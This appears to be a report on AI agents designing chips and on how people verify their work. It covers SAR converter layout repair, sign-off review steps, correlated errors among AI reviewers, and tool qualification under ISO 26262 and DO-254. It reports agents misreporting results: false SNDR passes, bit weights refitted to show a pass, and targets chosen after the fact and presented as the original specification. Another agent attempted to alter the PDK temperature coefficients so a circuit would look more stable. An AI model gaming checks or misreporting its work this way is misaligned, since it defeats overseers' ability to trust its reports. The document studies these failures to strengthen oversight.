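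The specification-only run shows how one analog repair can undo another. The agent first stalled on distortion in the switch that samples the input, and the four human hints dealt with that. After layout, the wiring lengthened each conversion from 62 to 104 nanoseconds, exceeding the 97.7 available. A helper agent shrank the unit capacitors to save time, but this made the wiring's stray capacitance proportionally larger, and signal quality fell. At the deadline, the converter was 0.1 dB short of its target with typical transistors and failed with slow and fast ones.

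With only one reported run per condition, the difference between 18.9 and 26.8 hours could be partly luck. The difference between 0.9 and 8.9 hours for the first layout is harder to attribute to luck.

### Tracing the loss in the capacitor array

In all three runs, the converter lost 8 to 13 dB at the first extraction. Finding and repairing the causes took 8 to 14 hours, longer than any other stage.

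The agent had placed the unit capacitors for each bit symmetrically around the centre of the array, in a common-centroid layout, which cancels gradual variations across the silicon. SNDR still fell from 66.0 to 57.7 dB, or from about 10.7 to 9.3 effective bits.

The second checkpoint prompted the agent to remove one class of parasitics at a time from the extracted netlist and repeat the simulation. The whole loss came from coupling between two sets of wires. The capacitors in the array share a top plate, and the converter switches their bottom plates separately for each bit. If a wire to a bottom plate passes close to the shared top plate, it acts as a small extra capacitor and increases that bit's weight.

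The extra weight would be harmless if it were the same for every unit, because the ratios between the bits would stay the same. But the smaller bits have few units, and the agent had scattered these widely to keep them symmetrical. Their longer wires added more capacitance per unit than those of the largest bit, whose units sat close together. In an 11-bit converter, the largest bit is worth 1,024 of the smallest steps. If all the smaller bits are 1% too heavy in comparison, the output is wrong by about ten steps near the middle of the range.

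To confirm the cause, the agent put the extracted weights into a simple Python model of the converter, which reproduced the loss. It then rearranged the array in rings, with the small bits near the centre and the largest outside. This kept the symmetry, evened out the wiring and brought SNDR back to 63.6 dB.

Yoshioka credits the agent with working out that symmetry isn't enough. The agent mostly deserves that credit, but the human designer had already instructed it in a guideline to "equalize the wiring conditions of all unit capacitors". The agent followed the part of the guideline that is easy to see in a picture, but nothing measured the other part until the extraction. With a script that calculates the stray capacitance per unit for each bit, the agent could have tested the first layout against that instruction.

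### False passes and how they came to light

Yoshioka documents four false passes in the 11-bit runs. All of them satisfied the checks of the agents that produced them.

The largest error was in the porting run. The agent first reported a post-extraction SNDR of 66.99 dB, but the true figure was 57.67 dB. The extraction flow had treated capacitance between two signal wires as capacitance from each wire to ground. This removed the coupling in the capacitor array from the simulation, so the results didn't show a fault that was still in the layout. The error was found when resistance and capacitance from separate extractions were combined into one netlist.

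Recalculating the SNDR from the simulator's raw output would not have found this error, because the simulator was working from the wrong netlist. But the number itself should have made an analog engineer suspicious. It was 1 dB better than the schematic, and wiring rarely improves a converter. It was also as good as an ideal 11-bit converter can do at the input level used in the test, which was 1 dB below full scale:

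6.02 × 11 + 1.76 − 1 = 66.98 dB

In another case, a logic block passed LVS although some of its nets were unconnected. This can happen when the same connection is missing from both the layout and the netlist. Yoshioka's verifier ran LVS against the schematic that the agent had simulated, and a missing connection is more likely to show up as wrong behaviour in simulation.

An exported layout file had also lost its pin labels, so whoever placed the block on a larger chip would not have known which piece of metal was which pin. The independent checks and the checkpoints caught this fault and the unconnected nets.

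The last false pass came from the helper agent in the specification-only run. A converter's output is a string of bits, and the receiving circuit normally gives them weights of 1,024, 512, 256 and so on. After seeing the disappointing result, the helper calculated each bit's actual weight from the extracted capacitances, used those weights instead and reported a pass at 61.8 dB. A manufactured chip would need a calibration circuit to measure these weights, and this design had none. The supervising agent rejected the claim and required the standard weights.

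The PLL's design agent was better at checking its own work. It found an error in its noise calculation and withdrew milestones it had already reported. It also noticed a false lock indication at N = 23 in a revision that had passed earlier milestones.

The Analog Design Bench Team reviewed trial runs on other analog tasks and found that agents had tried to change the temperature coefficients in the PDK, which would have made a circuit look more stable than it was. The team then protected the PDK and let only the finished circuit out of the sandbox for checking.

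### A 13-bit converter in half an hour

Yoshioka also tried an agent without the supervisor, the checkpoints, the earlier design or any area target. He gave Gemini 4 Neon two short prompts, one for a 13-bit SAR converter up to the schematic and one for the layout, "in parallel". The agent set its own target of 74 dB and produced a schematic with 78.46 dB in 2.4 hours. Four subagents then drew the layout, which passed DRC and LVS after 28.6 minutes.

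After extraction, SNDR was 67.25 dB, or about 10.9 effective bits from a 13-bit converter. The simulation left out noise and wire resistance, so this figure is optimistic. The agent diagnosed the same problem as in the porting run. Each unit of the sparsely placed bits had 2.25 femtofarads of coupling, compared with 1.78 for units of the other bits.

It then stopped without repairing the layout. Its report included an improved figure of 70.60 dB, which it got by fitting the bit weights to the same 64 samples it was measuring. It also listed targets it had chosen afterwards as though they were in the original specification. Yoshioka excludes the 70.60 dB figure, which still falls short of 74 dB.

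Yoshioka acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of supervision from that of the model. But Gemini 4 Neon also designed the microphone circuit, where a review after extraction led it to rebuild part of the layout symmetrically. So the model can make this kind of repair, and the missing instruction was probably the main reason it didn't do so here. A better second prompt would have told the agent to keep working until the extracted circuit reached 74 dB, with wire resistance and noise included, and to report the result with standard bit weights.

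### Keeping a person inside the loop

ATLAS, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designs the same type of converter with much more human involvement. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2026) describes an expert who selects the research papers ATLAS draws on, tests each of its agents and corrects the testbench. People also supply most of its templates, which are known circuits for parts such as the comparator and the capacitor array. ATLAS first tries to write each part from scratch, and if that fails, it chooses a template and adapts it.

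For an 8-bit converter, the attempt from scratch contained errors, but the one using templates worked and reached 7.59 effective bits against a target of 7.5. A 4-bit version also met its targets. A 10-bit version reached only 8.93 effective bits against a target of 9.5, which Kochar and colleagues attribute partly to templates made for 8 bits.

ATLAS stops at the schematic, so nobody knows how its converters would perform after layout. The 8-bit design has a margin of 0.09 bits, or about half a decibel, while Yoshioka's converters lost at least 8 dB at first extraction. An 8-bit converter tolerates larger errors in its capacitor ratios than an 11-bit one, so it would probably lose less, but any loss above half a decibel would exceed its margin.

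The two studies don't show that an expert inside the loop gives worse results than one outside it, because most of ATLAS ran on GPT-4o, which is much older than the models Yoshioka used. The expert in ATLAS spent time correcting the testbench, which agents often get wrong. Correcting it takes far less time than designing the circuit, so a team that lets agents work unattended through layout could still have an analog engineer approve the testbench first.

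### Which analog tasks to delegate

Yoshioka rates ten kinds of work on the evidence of these runs and of the local-model tests on a commercial process.

| Task | Suitability for agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a schematic to a specification | Good | All three 11-bit schematics met the specification |
| Porting an earlier design | Very good | Smallest area, first clean layout in 0.9 h, no interventions |
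| Producing a layout that passes DRC and LVS | Good | Every block on the open process got there |
| Planning the floorplan and area from scratch | Fair | Without an area limit, the first PLL and delta-sigma layouts were 5 to 11 times their final size |
| Diagnosing and repairing losses after extraction | Fair | Agents found the causes, but needed 8 to 14 h and sometimes a helper |
| Precision converters and PLLs | Good | Both met their targets, using noise calculations set out in advance |
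| Drawing a layout with parallel subagents | Promising | Clean in 28.6 minutes, but short of its performance target |
| Debugging from symptoms, with local models | Poor | Neither model repaired the voltage regulator |
| Checking their own work | Poor to fair | False passes, though the PLL agent withdrew some of its own |
| Knowing when to stop | Poor | Agents kept optimising circuits that already passed |

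Larger tests support the rating for clean layouts. In *CASCoDe*, Wei, Liu and Pan (2026) report an agent system that produced layouts free of DRC and LVS errors for all 20 SKY130 amplifiers they tried. Of three established layout programs, one produced DRC-clean layouts for 15 of the amplifiers, another for one, and the third for none.

Results are less impressive when the layout also has to perform well. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents finished netlists to lay out and used an independent program to recheck each submission, partly by simulating it with parasitics. The best average scores were 80.26 out of 100 on 21 public tasks and 67.01 on 19 private ones based on taped-out circuits. One amplifier layout passed DRC and LVS but failed at extraction. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to ATLAS, gave agents the harder task of going from specification to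 layout, and only 35.2% of their final analog designs qualified. The agents had trouble fixing faults they had diagnosed and keeping improvements they had made.

Yoshioka's runs reached their targets far more often than that. The checkpoints, helper agents and long deadlines probably explain some of the difference, and the choice of circuits may too. A team that leaves out the supervision should expect results closer to those in *IC-Atlas*.

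An agent that keeps editing a design that already works can lose that design as well as waste time. In one run of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, an amplifier met its whole specification after about three hours. The agent had no access to the results of the hidden checks and kept editing for more than an hour. The version it submitted failed because its noise was 317.7 microvolts, above the limit of 300. The wrapper should save every version that passes the agent's own checks, so the final verification can go back to an earlier one.

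A team that needs many versions of one circuit must decide whether to keep the agent's layout program. Yoshioka treats these programs as disposable, because an agent can write a new one for each block. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Code Behind the Layout*, argue for keeping a shared generator, a program that draws the layout for any set of device sizes. A single edit can improve every version, but it can also break some. On one amplifier, 43 of GPT-6.1's edits and 12 of Claude Opus 5.5's passed every check at the original size but failed DRC at another. Claude's edited generators worked for 61% of unseen sizes when it could test only the original size, and for 79% when it tested the sizes most likely to fail. Yoshioka's approach is simpler for a circuit that a team will use only once.

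### What the simulations leave out

Yoshioka is the study's only author, and all the results come from simulation. Nobody has manufactured any of the four blocks. The layouts have no protection against static electricity and no pads, which are the metal areas that connect a chip to the outside world. Yoshioka also didn't test the blocks as part of a larger chip, where other circuits disturb the power supply and the silicon underneath.

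Such disturbances depend heavily on the layout. In *ICLayout-Bench*, an agent added contacts to the silicon around an amplifier's transistors, and the worst disturbance at the output fell from 1.31 to 0.037 millivolts in the benchmark's simplified model. DRC and LVS don't measure this effect, so a reviewer has to ask for a separate simulation.

For the SAR converters, the most important omission is device mismatch. Two capacitors designed with identical shapes differ slightly once manufactured, and the converter's accuracy depends on their ratios. Engineers estimate the effect with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the test many times with small random differences between the devices. Yoshioka ran none, and the simulations of the SAR converter also left out noise. The 63.7 dB result is therefore closer to a best case than to what a typical chip would achieve. Before using such a block,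 an engineer should ask for a Monte Carlo run on the extracted netlist with noise included, and for the share of simulated chips that reach 60 dB.

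## The sign-off review: what people still check, and how

Yoshioka caught the false passes in the analog runs only because verification was separate from design. The final review before release applies the same separation to a whole block or chip. Reviewers can use the agent's report to see what changed, but they have to verify every result independently.

### Six steps before release

The team first stops the agent and freezes the inputs: the RTL, netlist, layout, constraints, waivers, tests, rule files, cell libraries and tool versions. It records a checksum for each file and keeps the last versions that a person approved before the run, for reviewers to compare against. The team should also set the pass criteria before the run. *AgenticECO* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) enforces this for an agent that repairs spacing violations in stacked chips. After a failure, the agent can change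 its repair method but not the criteria for accepting a repair.

An agent that stops when its visible tests pass may stop too early. *AIChipBench* (2026), which has agents write and optimise RTL for AI accelerators, describes a submission that passed every check the agent could see but, once frozen, failed both the full public tests and a held-out set. In one part of the benchmark, agents submitted an incorrect design in 194 of 1,536 attempts.

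The second step is to copy the frozen files to a clean directory and rerun every sign-off check under an account the agent can't write to. The checks include the functional tests, formal proofs, equivalence check, parasitic extraction, timing at all corners, DRC and LVS. The review team supplies the scripts. Ren and colleagues use a fixed program that reads only tool output, not the agent's text. It uses the finished layout database, not the agent's requests, to work out what the agent changed, and it archives its source code with every verdict.

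The checks need testing as well. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (Noori Zadeh, Prasad and Elamien, 2026) describes agents that took a filter for heart signals from a written specification to a layout. The researchers deliberately replaced one transistor with a high-voltage version. The default netlist comparison still passed because it matched only each device's type and polarity. A stricter comparison that also matched the device model detected the swap. Reviewers should run each check once on a design with a known fault and stop relying on any check that misses the fault.

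Next, reviewers recompute the main figures from raw data with a script that the design agent didn't write. The filter's specification required a phase lag of at least 330 degrees. The agents' measurement code reported 368.6 degrees when the true value was 320.7. The agents found this error themselves, and the correction ruled out their strongest candidate. Repeating the simulation with the same measurement code would have repeated the error. For a digital block, a reviewer can take the slowest path's arrival time from the tool's raw output and calculate the slack by hand.

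In the fourth step, reviewers read the changes to constraints, waivers, exclusions and tests before they read the design, because these files determine what the earlier results mean. The changes are also fairly short. A run that rewrites 3,000 lines of RTL may alter only eight lines of constraints.

New timing exceptions deserve more suspicion than missing ones because only new ones can hide a violation. *SDCoder* also penalises extra exceptions more heavily than missing ones during training. For tests and assertions, deletions are more worrying than additions.

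In *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* (2025), Thomas Andersen, who works on AI at Synopsys, recommends reviewing constraint edits and verification exemptions like code changes, with a short note of the reason for each. It is probably better to look at the change before reading the agent's reason, since a plausible explanation makes it easy to agree.

Reviewers then identify what the checks don't cover. Yoshioka's last checkpoint includes asking the design agent for these gaps, and its answer is a good first draft of the list. *ChipArc* (2026) lists the gaps in the public tests of an encryption circuit. The tests use only a few hand-written timings, check the answers but not the protocol for exchanging them, and measure no physical properties.

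Human reviewers can request checks that the agents didn't run. After an agent had verified the filter's schematic and signed it off, a reviewer requested a symbolic analysis, which derives an exact formula for the circuit's response. It showed that two of the filter's poles, which shape that response, changed character in 7 of 45 combinations of process, voltage and temperature. Tests that vary one condition at a time miss this. The finished layout met its specification under nominal conditions, but it met every requirement in only 16 of the 45 combinations.

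In the last step, a named person records a decision on each item. In the filter project, a human accepted a missed phase target at one corner. The human also approved some rows of dummy devices, then reversed the decision after a measurement showed that they took up 5.6% of the area. A written reason makes it easier to revisit such decisions. An invented entry for the timer might read:

```
Item       coverage exclusion 14: overflow branch, timer.v
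Version    checksum 9f3c61
Evidence   agent's note calls the branch unreachable; no proof
Decision   rejected; agent to supply a formal proof
Name       A. Mori, verification lead, 3 March
```

If anyone changes a file afterwards, the team has to repeat the checks that depend on it.

A second agent can do much of the work in each step:

| Step | A second agent may | A person must | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
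| Freeze the inputs | Copy files and compare checksums | Confirm which constraints and criteria apply | The files may not show what the company agreed with its customer |
| Rerun the checks | Start the jobs and explain failures | Approve the scripts | The script determines what the tool checks |
| Recompute the figures | Write a separate calculation | Work through one case by hand | Both agents may use the same wrong formula |
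| Read the changes | List them and flag the unusual ones | Decide on every new exception, waiver and exclusion | The answer often depends on unwritten intent |
| Look for gaps | Draft a list of possible failures | Add to the list and choose what to investigate | The agent may not know how customers will use the chip |
| Record decisions | Fill in the evidence and versions | Decide, and put a name to it | Someone has to accept the remaining risk |

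### What "self-verifying" covers

Siemens says it checks an agent's every decision against deterministic engines, and there is a good case for doing so. A simulator gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, however the agent explains its decision. Checking at every step also stops an early mistake from spoiling the rest of an overnight run.

Asking another language model for its opinion is much less reliable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a later recheck classed 55 of them as wrong. Although the models could read the code and run their own tests, they accepted the wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews, and every combination of model and effort setting accepted at least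 45% of them. The reviewers' true error rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked.

Siemens is right that engines can test the results of an agent's decisions, but they don't check the agent's decisions about their inputs. If the agent left −40 °C off the list in the overnight library run, for example, the simulator would not detect the omission. Every critical failure in Yoshioka's study was in a layout that had passed DRC and LVS, and Yoshioka describes agents as "completely blind to everything those checks omit".

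Results from Ren and colleagues' system suggest that the idea can work well when people control the inputs. The agent cleared seven of nine violations in three small designs, while a complete reroute and the layout tool's built-in repair cleared two each. Every accepted repair also passed fresh extraction, timing analysis, DRC and a check that the connections were unchanged. But people had chosen the criteria, and a repair could pass on a design that already missed its timing target as long as it didn't make the timing worse.

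"Self-verifying" fairly describes a bounded task like this one, but Siemens applies the term to the full EDA lifecycle, which includes specifications and test plans that no physics engine can check.

People in the chip industry disagree about how long humans need to stay in control. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI’s Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, Andersen says people must remain in control for quite some time, or the industry will build a lot of chips that don't work. Sridhar Boinapally of Intel isn't so sure, because people make many errors too. Alex Starr of AMD expects full autonomy eventually, with different agents verifying what people review now so that nobody depends on a single model.

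### Whether a second agent is independent

Starr's plan depends on the agents making different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

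The table combines these correlations with invented error rates. The first checker accepts 20% of false claims in every row.

| Second checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

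If their errors were independent, two equally accurate checkers would both accept only 4%. Changing the model family helps a little, but halving the second checker's error rate helps more. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing families. The rate of shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

A model may also be more likely to miss an error when it checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself. The models judged the answers in a fresh session and didn't know who had written them, so a new conversation doesn't make a model independent of its earlier work. When the models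 solved the problem again without seeing the old answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Larger models working on chips may behave differently, but a team should test that before relying on it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to engineering work, with 150 errors planted in code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had apparently written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model was no better than the original.

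Other studies disagree about how much the strongest models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 20.6% on average when they judged agents' coding work. The two use different measures and tasks, and neither shows how correlated errors would be in chip reviews. Shared mistakes do occur in real design work, as in Yoshioka's study, where agents from Anthropic and Google made the same wiring mistake in their capacitor arrays.

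Changing the model doesn't help if the material lacks a necessary fact. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in a set of short functions, such as a page count that was off by one. Other functions were wrong only by the conventions of their field, such as one that always divided an insurance premium by 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. A firmware team's unwritten expectation that the timer's interrupt repeats every three cycles is also a fact that the material can leave out.

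Noori Zadeh and colleagues ran their designing and verifying agents on the same model, Claude Opus 5. The verifier is still useful because it generates a new netlist and simulates it again instead of reading the designer's results. It can't repair a design, so it never checks its own work. Another agent reviews layouts and refuses to check a layout program it wrote. If the designer and verifier misread the specification in the same way, none of these measures would reveal the error.

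A second agent on the same model can therefore count as an independent reviewer when a tool produces the result and the review team controls the script, as in a DRC rerun. It shouldn't count as one when the result is a judgement, such as whether a timing exception matches the specification. A different, equally strong model is a useful extra reader for such judgements, but a person should still make the decision.

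The question put to the second agent also matters. Jin and colleagues found that the model accepted fewer wrong answers when they reduced an answer to one visible detail and had the model observe that detail without seeing the answer. For the timer, asking "Is this design correct?" encourages the agent to agree. It is better to ask it to work out from the specification alone when the interrupt should rise if software writes 3 in cycle 10. A script can then compare the agent's answer with the simulation.

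### A review budget

Krishna and colleagues found at Verkor that agents can produce changes much faster than people can review them. Software teams have a similar problem. In data that Shen and colleagues cite from more than 10,000 developers, review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

Engineers can have far less time for review than they need. Suppose an agent makes three runs a week with 200 changes in each, and a careful review takes six minutes per change. Reviewing every change would take 60 hours a week. If two engineers can each spare ten hours a week, they have a third of that time. They could spend two minutes on each change, but then they would rush the dangerous ones.

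Andersen suggests dividing decisions into those the system approves automatically, those that need review and those that people always make. Applied to one run, with invented numbers, this might give:

| Changes | Number | Who reviews them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisations that pass a separate equivalence check and timing run | 150 | Nobody, except for a random sample of 15 at 4 minutes each | 1 hour |
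| Changes to behaviour or new tests | 40 | An engineer, at 6 minutes each | 4 hours |
| Changes to constraints, waivers, exclusions or existing tests | 10 | The responsible person, at 15 minutes each | 2.5 hours |

The total is 7.5 hours per run, or 22.5 hours a week. Sorting saves 37.5 hours and more than doubles the time for each of the riskiest changes. A script should sort the changes by which files they affect and which checks passed. If the agent sorted its own changes, it could mistakenly put a harmful one in the automatic group.

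The team is still 2.5 hours short. Dropping the random samples would save three hours, but the samples are the team's only direct check on whether the automatic group is safe. Running the agent less often or giving it a smaller task would be better.

Sampling can't be relied on to catch the mistakes in any single release. If 3 of the 150 automatic changes are wrong, a random sample of 15 has a 27% chance of including at least one of them. Over ten such runs, the chance rises to 96%. The team can therefore learn from the samples within a few weeks whether it has put the wrong kinds of change in the automatic group, but the samples will miss most individual mistakes.

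AI reviewers can help people decide which changes to read first. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews, and a review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents, so it makes sense to move rejected changes up the queue. But the reviewers also accepted so many wrong changes that their approval doesn't justify skipping a change.

### How reviewers lose their attention

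Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with 29 professional developers, in which those who started from an AI-generated review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what is probably the same experiment, reports that the AI reviews helped developers find more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

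A chip engineer who begins with the agent's list of risky changes could easily make the same mistake. One remedy is for the engineer to read the constraints and waivers first, write down any concerns, and then open the agent's list. This order would at least give the engineer a chance to look at places the agent didn't mention, though the experiment didn't test it.

Labelling work as AI-made probably won't make people review it more carefully. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. Each piece came with its author's job level and a statement of whether the author had used AI. The job level affected the ratings, but the statement about AI didn't. A team might therefore hide the name of the engineer who submitted an agent's change until the review is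 finished.

These were software reviews, and chip reviews differ from them in cost and pace. For evidence on time pressure, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has to rely on an experiment in pathology, a field even further from chip design. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill development among people who review AI-written code, especially junior and mid-level reviewers. Until there are studies of chip engineers, a team should measure its own reviewers' performance.

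A team can test its reviewers by planting faults in the review queue, much as engineers use fault injection to test a testbench. A colleague adds some realistic mistakes, such as a two-cycle exception that nobody can justify or a missing timing corner, and counts how many the reviewers catch. The planted changes must stay in a separate copy, and the team can use the checksums from the design freeze to confirm that none has reached the release.

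Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults in a month. Their detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. One month's figure is too imprecise to compare two engineers, though a fall over several months would be worth investigating. At 15 minutes each, the 20 faults take up five of the roughly 80 review hours available. Knowing that some changes contain planted faults may also keep reviewers alert, but that effect needs testing too.

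### Where future reviewers get their practice

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described the longer-term problem in industrial processes where machines had taken over routine control and operators stepped in when something went wrong. As Yoshioka summarises the argument, automation leaves people with the hardest problems and takes away the daily practice that prepares them for it.

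*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that Bainbridge's evidence predates modern AI and that applying it to code review is an analogy. The analogy seems close for sign-off, because an engineer who has only approved an agent's timing exceptions may never have had to find a bad one. Engineers who have closed timing by hand have seen many bad exceptions and learned why they were tempting.

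The concern about junior engineers that Rajendiran reported from the June panel may already be coming true. Electronics For You's *Why AI Cannot Take the Blame for a $100 Million Chip Failure* says that AI in chip verification is eliminating roles where beginners train. It draws on an interview with Amit Chaurasiya, a verification manager at Qualcomm, who thinks AI is already very good at scripting and managing regressions but weak at the judgement needed for debugging. Yoshioka asks where the next generation of analog designers will learn which wire on a layout matters most if they no longer draw layouts or debug failed chips.

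Yoshioka proposes turning senior engineers' unwritten criteria into automatic checks, which would help both junior designers and agents. He also proposes teaching students to spot what is wrong with a layout instead of how to draw one. But such checks can catch only kinds of failure that someone has already recognised, and people may not be able to learn to spot faults without first making and repairing their own. Andersen's notes on constraint edits and exemptions would at least give new engineers real decisions to study, including rejected alternatives.

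Manual rotations are a more direct remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A chip team could have each engineer close timing on a small block without an agent every few months. Archived projects could serve as the simulator, since the team already knows which bugs a reviewer should find.

Rotations take engineering time and may not work, so a team can test them with the planted faults. Half the reviewers do a rotation first, and the other half do theirs three months later. In between, both groups review the same planted faults. A small team could detect only a large difference between the groups, but that would still help it decide how much manual work to keep.

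## Who answers for the chip: standards, contracts and liability

When an AI agent's mistake reaches a finished chip, people and companies bear the consequences, because the agent can't pay for new masks or be sued. Within the company, the consequences fall on the people who approved the design and the managers who decided how long they had to review it. Outside the company, safety standards determine what evidence a chip for a car or an aircraft needs, contracts determine who pays for most failures, and product liability law provides compensation for people who get hurt.

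### Rating an agent for a car chip

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a team to assess the software tools it uses on safety-related designs. The team rates each use separately, so the same agent could do well at repairing wires and badly at writing tests. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines the two parts of the rating:

- Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction couldn't put an error into the design or let one go undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.
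- Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that its process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team has to gather evidence that the tool itself is reliable enough, for instance by testing it or assessing how its maker developed it.

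Siemens expects many uses of EDA tools to be TI2, and any agent that edits a design is TI2 too. The tool confidence level (TCL) then depends on how likely the tool's errors are to be detected. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that even a tool that affects safety can be TCL1 if the user's existing process is highly likely to catch all its errors. Tools don't all have to be TCL1, though, and Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls the belief that they do a common misconception.

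Suppose an agent repairs negative slack in a timer that helps control a car's brakes. The team lists the errors the agent could make and what would catch each one. The ratings here are judgements that a safety assessor might dispute.

| Possible error | What would catch it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A new gate changes the logic | Equivalence check against the approved netlist | TD1 |
| A path is still too slow when the chip is hot | Fresh timing run at every required corner | TD1 |
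| A moved wire touches another | Fresh DRC and LVS | TD1 |
| A new timing exception hides a slow path | An engineer decides whether the exception is justified | TD2 |

The hardest error to detect sets the rating for the whole task, so the agent is rated TCL2. If the team relied on the agent's own report instead of these checks, every row would be TD3 and the agent would be rated TCL3. The team could reach TCL1 if it barred the agent from adding exceptions and ran the final timing analysis with constraints the team had approved beforehand. Proposing exceptions would then be a separate task with its own rating. The equivalence checker and the timing tool also need ratings because the argument now relies on them.

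The definitions don't attach a percentage to "high" confidence. A team can support its choice by planting realistic faults. If it plants 299 independent faults and its checks catch them all, the team can be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 99% of faults of that kind. The result doesn't cover kinds of fault that the team didn't plant.

### Checking the output instead of the tool in aviation

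Airborne hardware has followed the standard DO-254 since 2000. The main US guidance on custom chips is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). It applies to hardware at assurance levels A to C; a failure at level A could be catastrophic. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), isn't mandatory, but a company that takes another route must show equivalent safety and get the regulator's approval.

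The assessment of a tool goes roughly like this:

1. Identify the tool, its version and the environment it runs in.
2. State which part of the work it supports.
3. Ask whether someone checks its output by independent means. If so, the tool needs no qualification.
4. If not, ask whether it is a design tool for level A, B or C hardware, or a verification tool for level A or B. Other tools need no further work.
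5. Ask whether the tool has a relevant history of correct results.
6. If it doesn't, qualify it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs*, the demanding form of qualification applies to design tools at levels A and B, while the other tools get a basic one.

Siemens (2023) reports that "clever project teams" used steps 3 and 5, independent assessment and tool history, to avoid qualification, often without sufficient evidence. The regulators' newer guidance is stricter. Under the FAA text, an independent assessment has to verify that the tool's output is correct and justify how much of the output it covers. It should also account for every error that the tool might put into the design or overlook during verification. A company that relies on a tool's history must provide data showing that the tool will work for the proposed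 use, and for a design tool, that history can't replace the other evidence.

*Tool Assessment and Qualification Process*, by the verification-tool vendor Aldec, recommends reviewing results by hand where feasible. Manual review is feasible for a short report but not for a layout with a million cells. An independent check of an agent's layout would consist of the separate timing, equivalence, DRC and LVS runs of an ordinary sign-off review, plus an argument that together they cover every kind of error the agent could have made.

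Agents that write tests face a further requirement under DO-254. The standard exempts tools that only measure how complete the testing is, such as ordinary coverage tools, from assessment. But if a tool generates tests and uses coverage to decide when it has verified the requirements, the FAA treats it as a verification tool. AgentDV, the test-writing system that stops after two rounds without better coverage, works in much this way, so a team using it on level A or B hardware would have to assess its output or qualify the tool.

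The guidance also calls for a review of every test case to confirm that it suits the requirement it is meant to test. If an agent writes 2,000 tests and each takes three minutes to review, the review takes 100 hours. A second model could do some of it, but its verdicts would also be tool output that someone has to assess.

### A tool that varies and gets replaced

Both schemes suit a versioned tool that behaves consistently. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the model's settings, its prompt, its skill files and its wrappers, and changing any of them can change the kinds of mistake it makes. If the model runs in a cloud service, the provider may also retire it during a chip project.

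Qualification is the area most affected by agents' varying answers and forced model updates. Testing an agent gives an error rate for one configuration, but the next run may still produce a mistake that never came up in the tests. A good track record is also weaker evidence, because a model may be withdrawn before the chip design is finished. A local model with frozen weights avoids forced updates, but it can still give different answers to the same question.

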